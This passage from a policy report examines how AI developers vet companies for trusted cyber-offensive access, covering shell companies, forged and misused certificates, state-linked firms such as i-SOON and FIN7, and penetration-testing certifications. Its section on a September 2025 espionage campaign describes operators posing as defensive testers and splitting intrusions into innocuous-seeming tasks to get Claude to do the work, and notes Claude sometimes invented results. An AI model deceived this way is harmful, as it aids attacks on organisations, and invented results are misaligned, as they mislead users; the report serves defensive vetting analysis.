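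The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 enquiries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reported that offers without any ID had risen from 8.7% to 10% of enquiries, and demands for certified ID had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. Because refusals also rose and the pool of agents was different, this is weak evidence that compliance declined, but better evidence that a decade of stricter rules had not improved it much.

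A related experiment tested banks, whose KYC checks AI developers have borrowed. Researchers asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for corporate accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks treated risky and harmless shell companies almost alike. The amount of money the customer offered also made little difference, which suggests habit more than greed. An AI developer's reviewers could easily fall into the same routine, especially with a two-day target.

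### The second Stripe, Inc.

Website certificates provide a well-documented test of how much a genuine company registration proves. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right domain. For an extended-validation (EV) certificate, the issuer, called a certificate authority, also checks the company behind the site. The industry's *Verification Requirements* cover whether the company legally exists, is present at a physical address and is operating. Browsers used to show the company's name beside the web address of a site with an EV certificate.

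In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it from Comodo CA. According to Carroll, as quoted by Bram.us, the company cost $100 to register, the certificate cost $77, and the work took less than an hour. The whole process took about 48 hours. Some browsers then showed the same company name for Carroll's site as for the site of the payments company Stripe.

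Every fact in the certificate was true. Company names are unique only within a register, so Kentucky could accept a name that another company had already registered in Delaware. The rules never guaranteed more than accurate facts. Under the current version, the CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, a certificate does not assure that a company is doing business, obeys the law or is "trustworthy, honest, or reputable in its business dealings".

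Comodo CA revoked the certificate in March 2018. In *The power to revoke lies with the CA*, Helme describes paying for a replacement from GoDaddy. GoDaddy revoked that one overnight, citing "cessation of operation", although Carroll's site was still running. Comodo CA, now called Sectigo, later apologised. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) attributes the mistake to an employee who had not been trained to handle two legitimate companies with the same name.

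Experts disagreed about whether the authorities had been wrong. In the mailing-list thread *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky* (Hardeman, 2018), Mozilla's Wayne Thayer pointed out that the rules require authorities to revoke misleading certificates. Others replied that accurate information about a real company cannot be misleading. Hardeman accepted that the certificate was valid, but thought this showed how little EV was worth. He suggested publishing requests so that others could object before authorities issued certificates. This would help with famous names, but would also let large companies obstruct small ones.

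Rowley and Hollebeek describe a more modest check at the certificate authority DigiCert. Its system compares each request with the EV certificates it has already issued. If the name belongs to another customer's account, staff normally ask that customer whether they authorised the request. AI developers could copy this check at little expense. They should also match registration numbers and jurisdictions, because a reviewer who compares only names will confuse the two companies called Stripe.

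Browser makers stopped displaying the company name in the address bar. Apple made the change in Safari in 2018. Google moved the name into a secondary menu in Chrome 77, and Chromium's *EV to Page Info* explains that users did not seem to behave more cautiously when the name was missing. The evidence included a very large field experiment by Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, reported in *The Web's Identity Crisis*. Firefox followed in version 70, after a user called hanno proposed the change in *Move EV cert UI out of URL Bar*.

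### How criminals get code-signing certificates

Carroll passed the check to make a point, but criminals have a financial reason to pass the same kind of check. A code-signing certificate attaches a verified developer's name to a program, so Windows shows fewer warnings when someone installs it. As with trusted access, the issuer checks an identity and then hands over something that attackers will pay for.

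Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, found 11,797 certificates from public authorities on malware. They could determine how the attacker got the certificate in only 536 cases. The attacker had stolen a legitimate developer's key in 238 of these, used the identity of a real company or person in 184, and used a fake identity in 114.

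The last two figures are less informative about shell companies than they seem. The researchers counted an identity as fake if it was missing from OpenCorporates, a large database of company registrations, so a properly registered shell would count as a stolen identity, and a real firm missing from the database would count as a fake. Shell companies do obtain certificates, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* records that the makers of the MegaCortex ransomware used certificates issued to fake companies.

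The study also found that certificate authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates found on malware. Across the ten largest authorities, the price of a certificate had no significant relationship with abuse, so a higher fee probably doesn't keep criminals out. Many holders had obtained several certificates under the same or slightly altered names, and in 315 cases a spare certificate allowed malware to survive a revocation. A developer that removes a company for misuse should therefore search new applications for the same officers, addresses and payment details.

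An attacker can impersonate an existing firm instead of setting up a shell company. ReversingLabs' *Digital certificates* describes an attacker who posed as an executive of a real company and used a domain that differed from the company's own only in its ending. The domain redirected web visitors to the company's real site, but replies to the attacker's emails went to the attacker. To guard against this, the reviewer should contact the company through a phone number or address that the applicant did not supply.

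Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group that created more than 1,000 certificates through Microsoft's own signing service and charged other criminals $5,000 to $9,000 to sign their malware. The group very likely passed the identity check with stolen US and Canadian identities. Each certificate lasted only 72 hours, which limited the damage each could do but did not stop the group from making more. Microsoft looked unusually good in Zhao and colleagues' data, but those data end in 2024, and Fox Tempest was selling its service by May 2025.

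*Code Signing Certificates* (Barysevich, 2018) found criminals selling certificates for $299 to $1,599. The increase since then may mean that the checks have become harder to pass, although Fox Tempest sold a signing service rather than the certificate itself. A ransomware gang can afford even the higher price.

### Registers of owners and bans on ownership

A reliable public register of beneficial owners would make many of these tricks harder. The United States has largely abandoned its own register. Companies began reporting their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, in January 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the duty only for foreign companies registered to do business there. The database was never open to the public, so AI developers could not have searched it.

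The EU's Court of Justice ended general public access to ownership registers in November 2022, on privacy grounds. A 2024 directive gave member states until July 2026 to reopen them to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and some prospective business partners. An AI developer could probably argue that it qualifies, but applying country by country would take too long if it has to decide within two days.

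Britain's register is still public. Findley, Gullo and colleagues complained in 2022 that nobody checked its entries, one of which named a "Mr Jesus Christ" and gave his residence as Heaven. Since November 2025 Britain has been phasing in identity checks for directors and declared owners. These checks should remove invented people, but they will not remove real people who lend their names, as the Americans did for North Korean workers.

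Developers also need ownership information to apply their own rules. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever the companies operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those places. US sanctions have a similar rule, but it applies to ownership of 50% or more.

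"Indirectly" can be hard to apply. Suppose a barred company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the applicant. The barred company can outvote everyone else at the holding company, which can do the same at the applicant, even though multiplying the shares gives only 36%, well below the limit. The US sanctions rule is based only on ownership, not control, but it traces ownership one company at a time. The holding company is covered because a barred company owns at least half of it, and the applicant is then covered in the same way. Anthropic's rule should also work like this, because its purpose is to exclude foreign control.

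The larger difficulty is getting evidence of ownership. Anthropic's list of what organisations should prepare doesn't include it, and most US state registers don't record it. Unless reviewers or their vendor look further, the ban will mostly catch companies that answer honestly and subsidiaries of well-known groups. It also excludes these companies' security staff, even if their work is legitimate. Requiring a signed ownership declaration would be a simple improvement. It wouldn't prevent lying, but it would give the developer a clear reason to end access if a lie were discovered.

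### A four-month-old testing firm

Tidewrack Security LLC is a fictitious company that two people formed in Delaware in August 2026. It applies for Red Team Access in December, and all its papers are in order.

The name and number match Delaware's register, which also confirms the August formation date. The company is in good standing, but this means almost nothing because its first annual tax is not yet due. The registered address belongs to an agent that serves thousands of companies, and the working address is a shared office. The email domain is as old as the company, and the applicant answers a message sent there. The applicant claims to be a managing member, but the operating agreement that would prove this is not public. The company declares that each founder owns half, and no public record confirms or contradicts this. Neither founder's name is on a sanctions list.

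An honest start-up would produce these results, but so would a shell company that a criminal set up for a few hundred dollars with two willing people acting as founders. The reviewer still doesn't know who paid for the company, who gives the founders instructions, or whether it has ever tested anything.

Under Anthropic's one-year rule, Tidewrack will probably have to wait until August 2027 for Red Team Access. It may qualify for Defense Access in the meantime, which seems a fair result if the founders are honest and limits the harm if they aren't. For a developer without an age rule, or one considering an exception, these questions would tell the reviewer more than another registry search:

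- **Where did the first money come from?** Founders can usually show savings, a bank loan or a named investor. A payment from an unexplained company needs following up.
- **What did the founders do last year?** A former employer can confirm this, provided the reviewer finds the phone number independently.
- **Who is the first client, and who there approved the test?** A new firm may have no client yet, so a missing answer is a reason for a lower tier and not for refusal.
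- **Does the firm have liability insurance for testing?** Many clients insist on it, and a company that exists only to pass a check has little other reason to buy it.
- **Which planned job needs this tier?** The person who will do the work should explain it in a live conversation, including what the client has forbidden.
- **Can anyone else direct the company or take its profits?** The founders should disclose loans, options and side agreements in writing.

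An honest founder could answer most of these questions in an afternoon. A criminal could forge some of the answers, but would have to keep those about the money, the work history and the client consistent, and would risk being exposed by a phone call to someone outside the scheme. The questions are much less useful against an established company that also works for a state, because it can answer nearly all of them truthfully.

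## Companies that work for state hackers

Governments that hack other countries often hire or create companies to do it. Some of these companies are shells, such as Hainan Xiandun, which China's Ministry of State Security allegedly used as cover for its hackers. Others are real security firms that also break into computers for the state. The best documented is i-SOON, a Chinese firm with products, investors and underpaid staff. Criminals have also set up companies, but to recruit people. The gang FIN7 invented two security firms and hired testers, some of whom could have believed the work was lawful.

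Each case requires different evidence. Questions about money, past work and clients can expose a shell company, but i-SOON could have answered most of them truthfully. A tester at one of FIN7's firms could have given honest but wrong answers, because the employer was deceiving the tester too.

### i-SOON as a business

In February 2024 someone posted more than 570 internal i-SOON files on the code-sharing site GitHub, including chat logs, price lists and contract books. In March 2025 US prosecutors unsealed charges against eight i-SOON employees and two Chinese police officers. HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* found no sign that anyone had doctored the files, but warned that subtle changes would be hard to detect and that sales documents may not be truthful. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* contains allegations, not court findings.

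Wu Haibo, an early member of China's first hacktivist group, ran i-SOON, which was registered in Shanghai in 2010. Prosecutors say the company worked with at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. It charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more if they wanted the contents analysed. Researchers quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* say it earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. i-SOON also hacked on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. In 2022 it allegedly stole emails from the New York State Assembly and offered them to several state security offices.

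i-SOON also sold tools. Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, studied a price list of 22 products that cost between ¥30,000 and ¥800,000 (about €3,500 to €103,000). An honest security firm could sell some of them. BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024) calls the Automated Penetration Testing Platform "probably a dual-use tool", and HarfangLab thinks i-SOON assembled it from free software that testers commonly use. Other products are harder to justify, such as one that took over Outlook mailboxes and kept copying new messages.

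i-SOON's paperwork used the ordinary language of the trade. Its internal documents called hacking "penetration testing", and the staff who did it had matching job titles. One "Network Technology Service Contract" appears in the contract book as the acquisition of email accounts. A "Technical Cooperation Agreement" probably meant a hacking job, in the BfV's reading.

Life at the company was mostly dull. Its chat logs include complaints about long hours and low pay, team-building events and charity work, according to Krebs on Security (2024). When one employee reported hacking a university, the boss replied that it wasn't on the target list. *Same Same, but Different* (Bernsen, 2024) counts about 130 names on the staff lists and describes investment rounds in 2016 and 2018, with talk of taking the company public. Wu put revenue for 2021 at 70 million yuan, a little under $10 million. Prosecutors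 put it at tens of millions of dollars, which would be consistent with Wu's figure if they meant yuan.

The leak also shows i-SOON's technical limits. In 2022 an engineer wrote that only four or five people in the department could break into systems. HarfangLab concluded that the company could not develop its own exploits, relied mostly on phishing, and had more trouble processing stolen data than stealing it. In one chat its leaders discussed flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. The police ministry had passed these flaws to provincial offices as unfinished demonstrations, and the leaders decided to wait for somebody else to produce working exploits. An AI model could have done that work, and exploit development is one of the uses that Anthropic's Red Team Access permits. Translating and summarising stolen email needs no special access, because an ordinary model does the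 same for any office.

### Other firms in China, Russia and Iran

The table lists six more companies that the US government has charged or sanctioned, or whose officers it has charged. The conduct described in the table is what the government alleged.

| Company | Apparent business | Alleged conduct | US action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu 404 (China) | Security services and data analysis | Intrusions at more than 100 companies | Charges against three officers, September 2020 |
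| Hainan Xiandun (China) | Technology development | Cover for hacking in a dozen countries between 2011 and 2018 | Charges against three intelligence officers and a hacker, July 2021 |
| Integrity Technology Group (China) | Security company listed in Shanghai | Infrastructure for the hacking group Flax Typhoon, 2022 to 2023 | Sanctions, January 2025 |
| Sichuan Juxinhe (China) | Network technology | Direct involvement in Salt Typhoon's intrusions at US telecoms companies | Sanctions, January 2025 |
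| Positive Technologies (Russia) | Large security vendor | Support for the FSB security service; conferences where Russian intelligence recruited | Sanctions, April 2021 |
| Mahak Rayan Afraz (Iran) | IT and security services | Front for the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command | Sanctions, April 2024 |

Chengdu 404 shows how little a company's description of itself can be trusted. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it publicly claimed to employ elite "white hat" hackers, who work only with permission, and offered penetration testing. i-SOON's founders implied in their chats that they drank with several of the people charged in the case.

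Hainan Xiandun showed far fewer signs of being a real contractor. Prosecutors said that staff at a local university helped manage its payroll and benefits and supplied its mailing address. The company advertised for translators, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2022 that it had recruited language students who didn't know what the documents they translated were for. Bernsen notes that state security officers gave the company malware, which a real contractor would be expected to supply itself.

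Integrity Technology Group was a public company and helped organise the Tianfu Cup alongside larger firms such as Huawei and Baidu. The FBI's director said in 2024 that the company's chairman had openly acknowledged gathering intelligence for Chinese security agencies. A stock market listing can therefore confirm that a firm is real, but not whom it works for.

Positive Technologies is a harder case because the US Treasury accused it of supporting Russian intelligence, but not of breaking into computers. The company called the accusations groundless. NTC Vulkan, a Moscow software firm, resembles i-SOON more closely. Documents that several newspapers published in March 2023 describe the firm's work on hacking tools for Russian military intelligence. It also had ordinary customers, including the bank Sberbank and the airline Aeroflot.

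Mahak Rayan Afraz had changed its name to Mehrsam Andisheh Saz Nik by the time the Treasury sanctioned it. A reviewer who searches only a company's current name can miss its history under earlier names, so the application form should include them.

### FIN7's two employers

The Justice Department says FIN7 stole more than 15 million payment card records from US businesses. The gang's first fake company, Combi Security, claimed to have offices in Russia and Israel and advertised penetration testing. Its website listed several of FIN7's victims as clients. Fedir Hladyr joined through Combi and became the gang's systems administrator. He admitted in his plea agreement that he had quickly realised he was working for a criminal enterprise. He stayed, and a US judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in April 2021.

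The second firm, Bastion Secure, was recruiting the same year. A source for the fraud researchers Gemini Advisory applied for a job there, and Gemini described the process in October 2021. The job paid $800 to $1,200 a month. After interviews and practice exercises, the source received access to a real company's network and instructions to find its administrators and backups. Bastion Secure offered no evidence that the company had agreed to a test. The software it used was FIN7's malware under another name, and Bastion Secure had copied most of its website from a genuine security firm.

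A recruit who had not yet worked this out could apply for trusted access with a real passport and an honest account of the job, so proving the recruit's identity would not help. The reviewer would have to contact the client whose systems the recruit was testing, using contact details that did not come from the employer. One call to a company on Combi's client list would probably have been enough.

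### An application from i-SOON

If i-SOON had applied under Anthropic's current rules in January 2024, a month before the leak, it would have sought Red Team Access as a small testing firm.

| Requirement | What i-SOON could have shown | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and registration number; at least a year old | A Shanghai registration from 2010 | Pass |
| Public information about its services | A website that named products and police customers | Pass |
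| Two testers with offensive security certificates | A training college for 3,000 students a year and several company-level certificates | Probably pass |
| A redacted contract, test report or client reference | Contracts with harmless titles | Pass |
| Attested background checks on staff | A register of employees in confidential work, with a column for overseas contacts | Pass |
| No match on sanctions lists | No listing at the time | Pass |
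| Location and ownership | Head office in Shanghai | Fail |

i-SOON might not have needed the small-firm route. The BfV found that it was a partner of China's national vulnerability database and had to supply at least five new flaws a year. A company that finds flaws regularly can probably also get a CVE credit. i-SOON's staff register is also better evidence of screening than many honest small firms could produce, although the company was screening for loyalty to the Chinese state.

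Only the country rule would certainly have stopped i-SOON, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI serves mainland China. Sanctions would have come much too late, since Britain sanctioned the company in December 2025, almost two years after the leak. Checking the registry wouldn't have revealed much in the meantime, because a company can stay registered after it stops operating. When reporters called the numbers listed for i-SOON after the US charges, nobody answered, according to Fortune (2025).

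A foreign subsidiary would weaken the one check that works. If i-SOON openly owned a testing company in Singapore, Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude it. If a business partner held the shares and took instructions informally, the rule would not formally apply, and a reviewer would need to find out who paid the company and who chose its targets. i-SOON had the money and patience to set this up, having opened three subsidiaries inside China between 2015 and 2020.

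i-SOON could also have bought the results from another company instead of applying itself. It already worked this way, paying another Chinese firm, NoSugarTech, each time it used a flaw in the messaging program QQ. Anthropic requires a second application for client work, in which a firm must explain how its service works and what customers receive. Under a managed service, customers receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, so they can't use the model directly, but a finished exploit may be all a client wants. Anthropic should also ask who the customers are, a question its published list doesn't include.

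OpenAI reserves trusted access for internal security work and rules out third-party access. Under an addendum to its terms, the customer must also pay for outsiders' legal claims if someone uses the access in breach of the rules. This gives an established reseller a reason to investigate its clients, but it would hardly worry a small company with no assets. OpenAI tells applicants that it does not expect its identity and use-case questions to prevent all misuse.

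### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Hackers working for a state have sometimes needed only to claim they had a company. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

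The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were carrying out defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or trying a password, that looked harmless individually. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, peaking at several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from scanning to breaking in. Claude sometimes invented results or reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its findings.

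China rejected the accusation, The Star reported in *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Anthropic named no victims and published no technical evidence that would let outsiders test the attribution. Its account of how the operators deceived the model is more reliable than its account of who employed them, because the company had access to the conversations but would have had to infer the employer.

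Under business verification, GTG-1002's claim about employment would have been worthless by itself, because telling the model about an employer doesn't change an account's tier. The group would have needed an approved company, a stolen account, or a way to do the work within the limits of an ordinary account. Getting an approved company takes months, which would matter to most criminals. A government that already employs dozens of firms like i-SOON could probably find one to put forward, though a firm in China would still have to get around the country rule.

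Verification would not have stopped the attackers from splitting the attack into harmless-looking pieces, which works on an ordinary account as long as the filters check each piece separately. It might even have delayed detection. Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long, and a verified testing firm would have a good explanation for sustained scanning of 30 organisations. The developer could test that explanation by picking three of the organisations and asking the firm for their authorisation letters within a day, since a real tester should have them on file.

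Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This is encouraging, although Anthropic may have missed some activity.

### Signs of state work, and the problem of nationality

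Some of what the leak revealed about i-SOON was already public. The company's website listed police departments as customers and described i-SOON as a reserve force for national defence. One of its 59 patents was for a "special investigative warfare platform". In October 2023, four months before the leak, the research newsletter Natto Thoughts examined i-SOON's links to the hackers around Chengdu 404. A reviewer who read Chinese could have found much of this in an afternoon, but probably couldn't do the same for every applicant.

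Security firms everywhere sell to the police, so a police customer alone is little evidence that a firm works for state hackers. Reviewers can learn more from whose computers the contract covers and what the customer gets. Bernsen found that contracts with an army branch in Hubei and a police bureau in Haikou required i-SOON to regularly deliver the contents of victims' mailboxes. A firm that defends its customers has no reason to do that. Reviewers should ask to see the description of the deliverables, which a firm can show on a video call if it can't send the document. Redaction often removes this description, and the title that remains can be as bland as those in i-SOON's contract book.

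Patents are easy to search and describe the technology a company thinks is worth protecting. But they also cast suspicion on lawful businesses, such as those that sell software for examining phones the police have seized.

Shared addresses and staff are better evidence against shell companies than against working firms. It was odd that a university handled Hainan Xiandun's payroll, but security firms in Chengdu, a centre of the industry, naturally hire from the same universities and from each other. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an espionage group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates in Hunan. One had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin. Thousands of innocent engineers must have a similar CV, and the group had no company for a business check to examine.

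Bernsen recommends following individuals instead of companies, because people stay in the trade after their companies disappear. The indictment supports this with the case of Liang Guodong, who allegedly tried to steal passwords from the US Commerce Department in 2018, after leaving i-SOON. Developers should check whether published indictments name anyone on a proposed testing team, in connection with either a current or a former employer. The leaked staff lists need more care, since they include finance and human resources staff as well as hackers. Finding someone on a list is a reason to ask what they did at the company, but not to refuse them.

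Nationality is a much worse signal. Screening by it would have missed the Americans who lent their names to North Korean workers, and the three former US intelligence and military personnel who admitted in 2021 to hacking for a company in the United Arab Emirates. It would also exclude many Chinese researchers with long public records of reporting flaws to Western companies. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022, after critics said it treated scientists with Chinese ties as suspects. A month earlier, prosecutors had dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

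The case for a country rule on companies rests on the laws they must obey. Companies in China must report the flaws they find to the government within 48 hours, and the BfV says that the security services can use the resulting databases. Even an honest firm in Shanghai would have to comply, as would the Shanghai office of a French firm. But if a Chinese citizen works for a testing firm in Dublin, the firm is subject to Irish law and controls what leaves its systems. Beijing could still pressure that employee's family, but a reviewer can't fairly judge that risk from a passport. Limiting what any single tester can export would reduce the risk without singling anyone out.

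## Professional certifications as evidence

Anthropic accepts both certificates held by individuals and accreditations held by firms as evidence of competence. Its examples of suitable certificates are OSCP, GPEN and CREST Registered Tester (CRT). Certificates matter most for small testing firms with no accreditation or CVE credit, which must have at least two certified testers. In-house teams can offer research or a test report instead of certificates.

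### What the exams test

The OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) exam comes closest to a real job. OffSec, the training company that runs it, gives candidates 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines on a private network, then 24 hours to write a report detailed enough for someone else to repeat every attack. Candidates need 70 of 100 points to pass. A proctor supervises them remotely, and OffSec bans AI chatbots and tools that exploit flaws automatically.

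The CRT is shorter and easier to supervise. Candidates have two and a half hours at a test centre, on a computer the centre supplies, to find known flaws and use them to retrieve pieces of data. They must score at least 60% on both networks and web applications. CREST considers a pass a sign of at least three years' experience. The exam doesn't ask candidates to develop exploits for new flaws, which is some of the riskiest work that Red Team Access allows.

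GPEN (GIAC Penetration Tester) is an open-book exam of 82 questions, some of which candidates answer by working on a virtual machine. CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional) covers security management broadly and involves no hacking. Its issuer, ISC2, also requires five years of paid work, confirmed by an existing member or, if the candidate doesn't know one, by ISC2 itself. According to an older guide from CREST, which sells competing exams, those years can be in any type of information assurance work. CISSP probably wouldn't count as an offensive certificate in an application to Anthropic, but it is the only one of the four that requires someone to vouch for the candidate's past, though not always someone who knows the candidate.

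| Certificate | Price | Valid for | What the issuer checks about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCP | About $1,700 with a course, in 2025 | OSCP for life; the newer OSCP+, from the same exam, for three years | Identity at the exam |
| CRT | £600, plus £275 for a compulsory entry-level exam | Three years | Two government IDs at the test centre |
| GPEN | About $1,000 without a course | Four years | Identity at the exam |
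| CISSP | $749 | Three years, with 120 hours of further training | Identity, work experience, and convictions the candidate declares |

The CRT prices come from CREST's *Certifications pricing & booking*. None of the four issuers makes candidates pass a criminal record check.

A tester can also get a CRT without taking its practical exam. Under CREST's *Certification Equivalency Recognition Programme*, anyone who passed the OSCP in the last three years and holds CREST's entry-level certificate can get the CRT for £100. The two certifications on a CV may therefore reflect only one practical exam, which is a reason not to give a tester extra credit for holding both. This doesn't weaken Anthropic's two-tester rule, which counts people rather than certificates.

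### What a firm's accreditation adds

According to CREST's *Membership FAQs*, a company applies for accreditation by submitting its policies and redacted evidence of how it works, and CREST reviews them within six weeks. A rejected company can resubmit once. Members renew every year, and CREST reassesses them periodically.

According to the older guide, which is more detailed, CREST rejected any firm with less than £500,000 of professional indemnity insurance and looked for staff screening that met BS 7858, a British standard for people who work in secure environments. It wanted to see template contracts and specifically did not want statements of work from actual jobs. This kind of review shows a lot about how a firm intends to work but very little about who its clients are.

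A firm can get CREST accreditation without employing anyone who has a CREST certificate. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* explains that CREST assesses staff on their skills, experience or other qualifications. Because Anthropic accepts an accreditation by itself, a firm could qualify for Red Team Access without any certified testers. This seems reasonable, since a review of the whole firm is better evidence than two exam passes.

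Reviewers need to check which status a firm has, because CREST also offers two entry levels, Pathway and Pathway+, that are not accreditations. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*, firms start by sharing company details and committing to a code of conduct, and Pathway+ adds a self-assessment. A full member may also be accredited only for a different service, such as incident response.

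CREST's *Annual membership options and fee structures* lists a first-year cost of £10,500 for the smallest firms: £1,500 to apply, £1,500 to join and £7,500 for the subscription. Small firms in poorer countries pay half. Tidewrack, the fictitious four-month-old company, could try to join CREST instead of waiting until August 2027, because Anthropic lists its one-year rule only for firms without an accreditation or similar proof. An honest start-up might struggle to justify the cost, which a ransomware gang could easily afford. The gang would also need the required insurance and policies, and a team that looked competent to an assessor. More than 70 firms joined in 2024, according to CREST (2025), so a newcomer wouldn't stand out.

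In July 2026 CREST added requirements on the use of AI to its penetration testing standard, as Compare the Cloud's *CREST introduces first independent AI standards for accredited cybersecurity providers* (2026) reported. Sims, in *Security Matters*, describes the part on AI-enabled testing as optional, so a firm's not having met that part is little evidence against it. A firm that has met it has shown an outside assessor how it controls AI during client work, which is close to what an AI developer wants to know.

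Anthropic also accepts CHECK, the British government's scheme for firms that test public-sector and critical infrastructure systems. CHECK provides better evidence about individuals, because every tester on a CHECK team must hold a security clearance. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which runs CHECK, makes customers responsible for verifying those clearances and investigating the firm's finances. The NCSC does not accept a CRT obtained through the OSCP.

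The last accreditation Anthropic names is for firms that carry out assessments for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. An accreditation body checks that these firms are competent and independent of the companies they assess, and reassesses them every two years. Accreditation is strong evidence that a firm is established, but weaker evidence that it has an offensive security team, because much of the assessment work is reviewing documents and security controls.

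### Forgery, impostors and leaked exams

Anyone can alter a PDF certificate, so reviewers should look for the issuer's record, starting from the issuer's website rather than a link in the application. Axact, a Pakistani company that *The New York Times* exposed in 2015, sold fake degrees and supported them with websites for invented accreditation bodies. An applicant could similarly set up a fake certificate directory.

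A genuine certificate may still belong to someone who didn't take the exam. In 2015 US prosecutors charged 15 Chinese nationals over a scheme in which impostors used forged passports to sit university entrance tests for other people. CREST's *CRT FAQs* describes a similar identity check for the CRT, although a second ID makes it somewhat harder to defeat. OffSec's remote exam seems more exposed to outside help, because it lasts almost a day and candidates are expected to take breaks for meals and sleep. AI models have also become good at the kind of work the exam tests, so OffSec depends heavily on its proctors to enforce its ban on them. An OSCP from 2019 doesn't raise that concern about AI use, but it is weaker evidence of the holder's present skills.

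Candidates can also cheat by learning the answers beforehand. CREST learned in August 2020 that someone had posted hundreds of files on GitHub and Dropbox, including material from NCC Group, a large British testing firm and CREST member. One note, quoted in Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". The files concerned CREST's senior exams in infrastructure and web applications, which rank above the CRT.

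CREST appointed an outside investigator, who interviewed 22 people in confidence. Muncaster (2021) reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that 25 of about 400 files contained material of concern. The investigation concluded that NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code of conduct and confidentiality agreements twice between 2012 and 2014. CREST held the company "vicariously responsible" but did not expel it. The person who posted the files was never identified, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021).

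CREST updated the exams, imposed new requirements on NCC Group, and said that members would have to make declarations about their training material. In its response, NCC Group (2021) emphasised that there was no evidence that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. This is only mildly reassuring, because the investigation began at least six years after the events, when an advantage would have been hard to detect. Expiry dates provide some protection, since someone who cheated in 2014 to get a three-year certificate would have had to pass again by 2017.

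In early 2019, someone published solutions to machines used in OffSec's OSCP exam. OffSec had begun supervising candidates by webcam in 2018, which makes impersonation harder but can't stop a candidate from using a memorised solution. Replacing the exam machines is a better remedy for that. OffSec changed the exam's structure in 2022 and 2024, though not only to prevent cheating.

Employers have a motive to tolerate cheating when certificates bring them business. Anthropic says in *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* that a firm's standing in its partner network depends on how many certified staff the firm has, and gives this as a reason for supervised exams with identity checks. The two-tester rule gives small security firms a similar motive.

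### Whether certified people behave better

Even a genuine certificate held by the person who earned it is weak evidence of good conduct, because attackers need the same skills it tests. A certified tester who turns to crime can also do more damage than an unskilled criminal.

No published study seems to compare misconduct among certified and uncertified testers. The closest evidence is from finance. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, in *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (2020), studied US investment advisers after a 2010 change to their qualifying exam reduced its coverage of rules and ethics. They compared advisers with the same employer, location and year, and found that those who had passed the version with more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. An exam can apparently influence behaviour, but the effect came from the ethics questions, and the OSCP and CRT are almost entirely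 technical. Mistreating a client is also a very different offence from hacking for a foreign government.

A better argument for certificates is that the holder has something to lose. CREST's candidates sign a code of conduct, and CREST can revoke the certificate of anyone who breaks it. But the *Code of Conduct* (2026), which binds every certificate holder, including those who work independently, covers only "CREST Assignments", meaning work that a member company carries out. A CRT holder who worked secretly for a criminal would seem to be outside most of the code, though CREST might still be able to act under a general rule against bringing CREST into disrepute.

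Revocation is also slow and mostly private. CREST's *Complaints Handling Process (Individuals)* (2025) covers complaints from clients or potential clients of its member companies, and complaints that CREST brings itself. An AI developer that caught a certified tester misusing a model would probably have to persuade CREST to bring the complaint itself. CREST expects to deal with most complaints within eight weeks, but it is unlikely to reach a final decision while legal proceedings are pending. The tester can appeal against revocation, and CREST decides which outsiders to tell. ISC2, by contrast, accepts complaints from any member of the public under the parts of its code on protecting society and acting honestly.

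A certificate can therefore remain valid after someone has complained about its holder. The threat of losing it probably deters salaried testers from taking small risks with careers they have spent money on. It would hardly deter someone protected by a state, or a criminal who expects to earn far more than the $1,700 an OSCP costs.

### How to check a certificate

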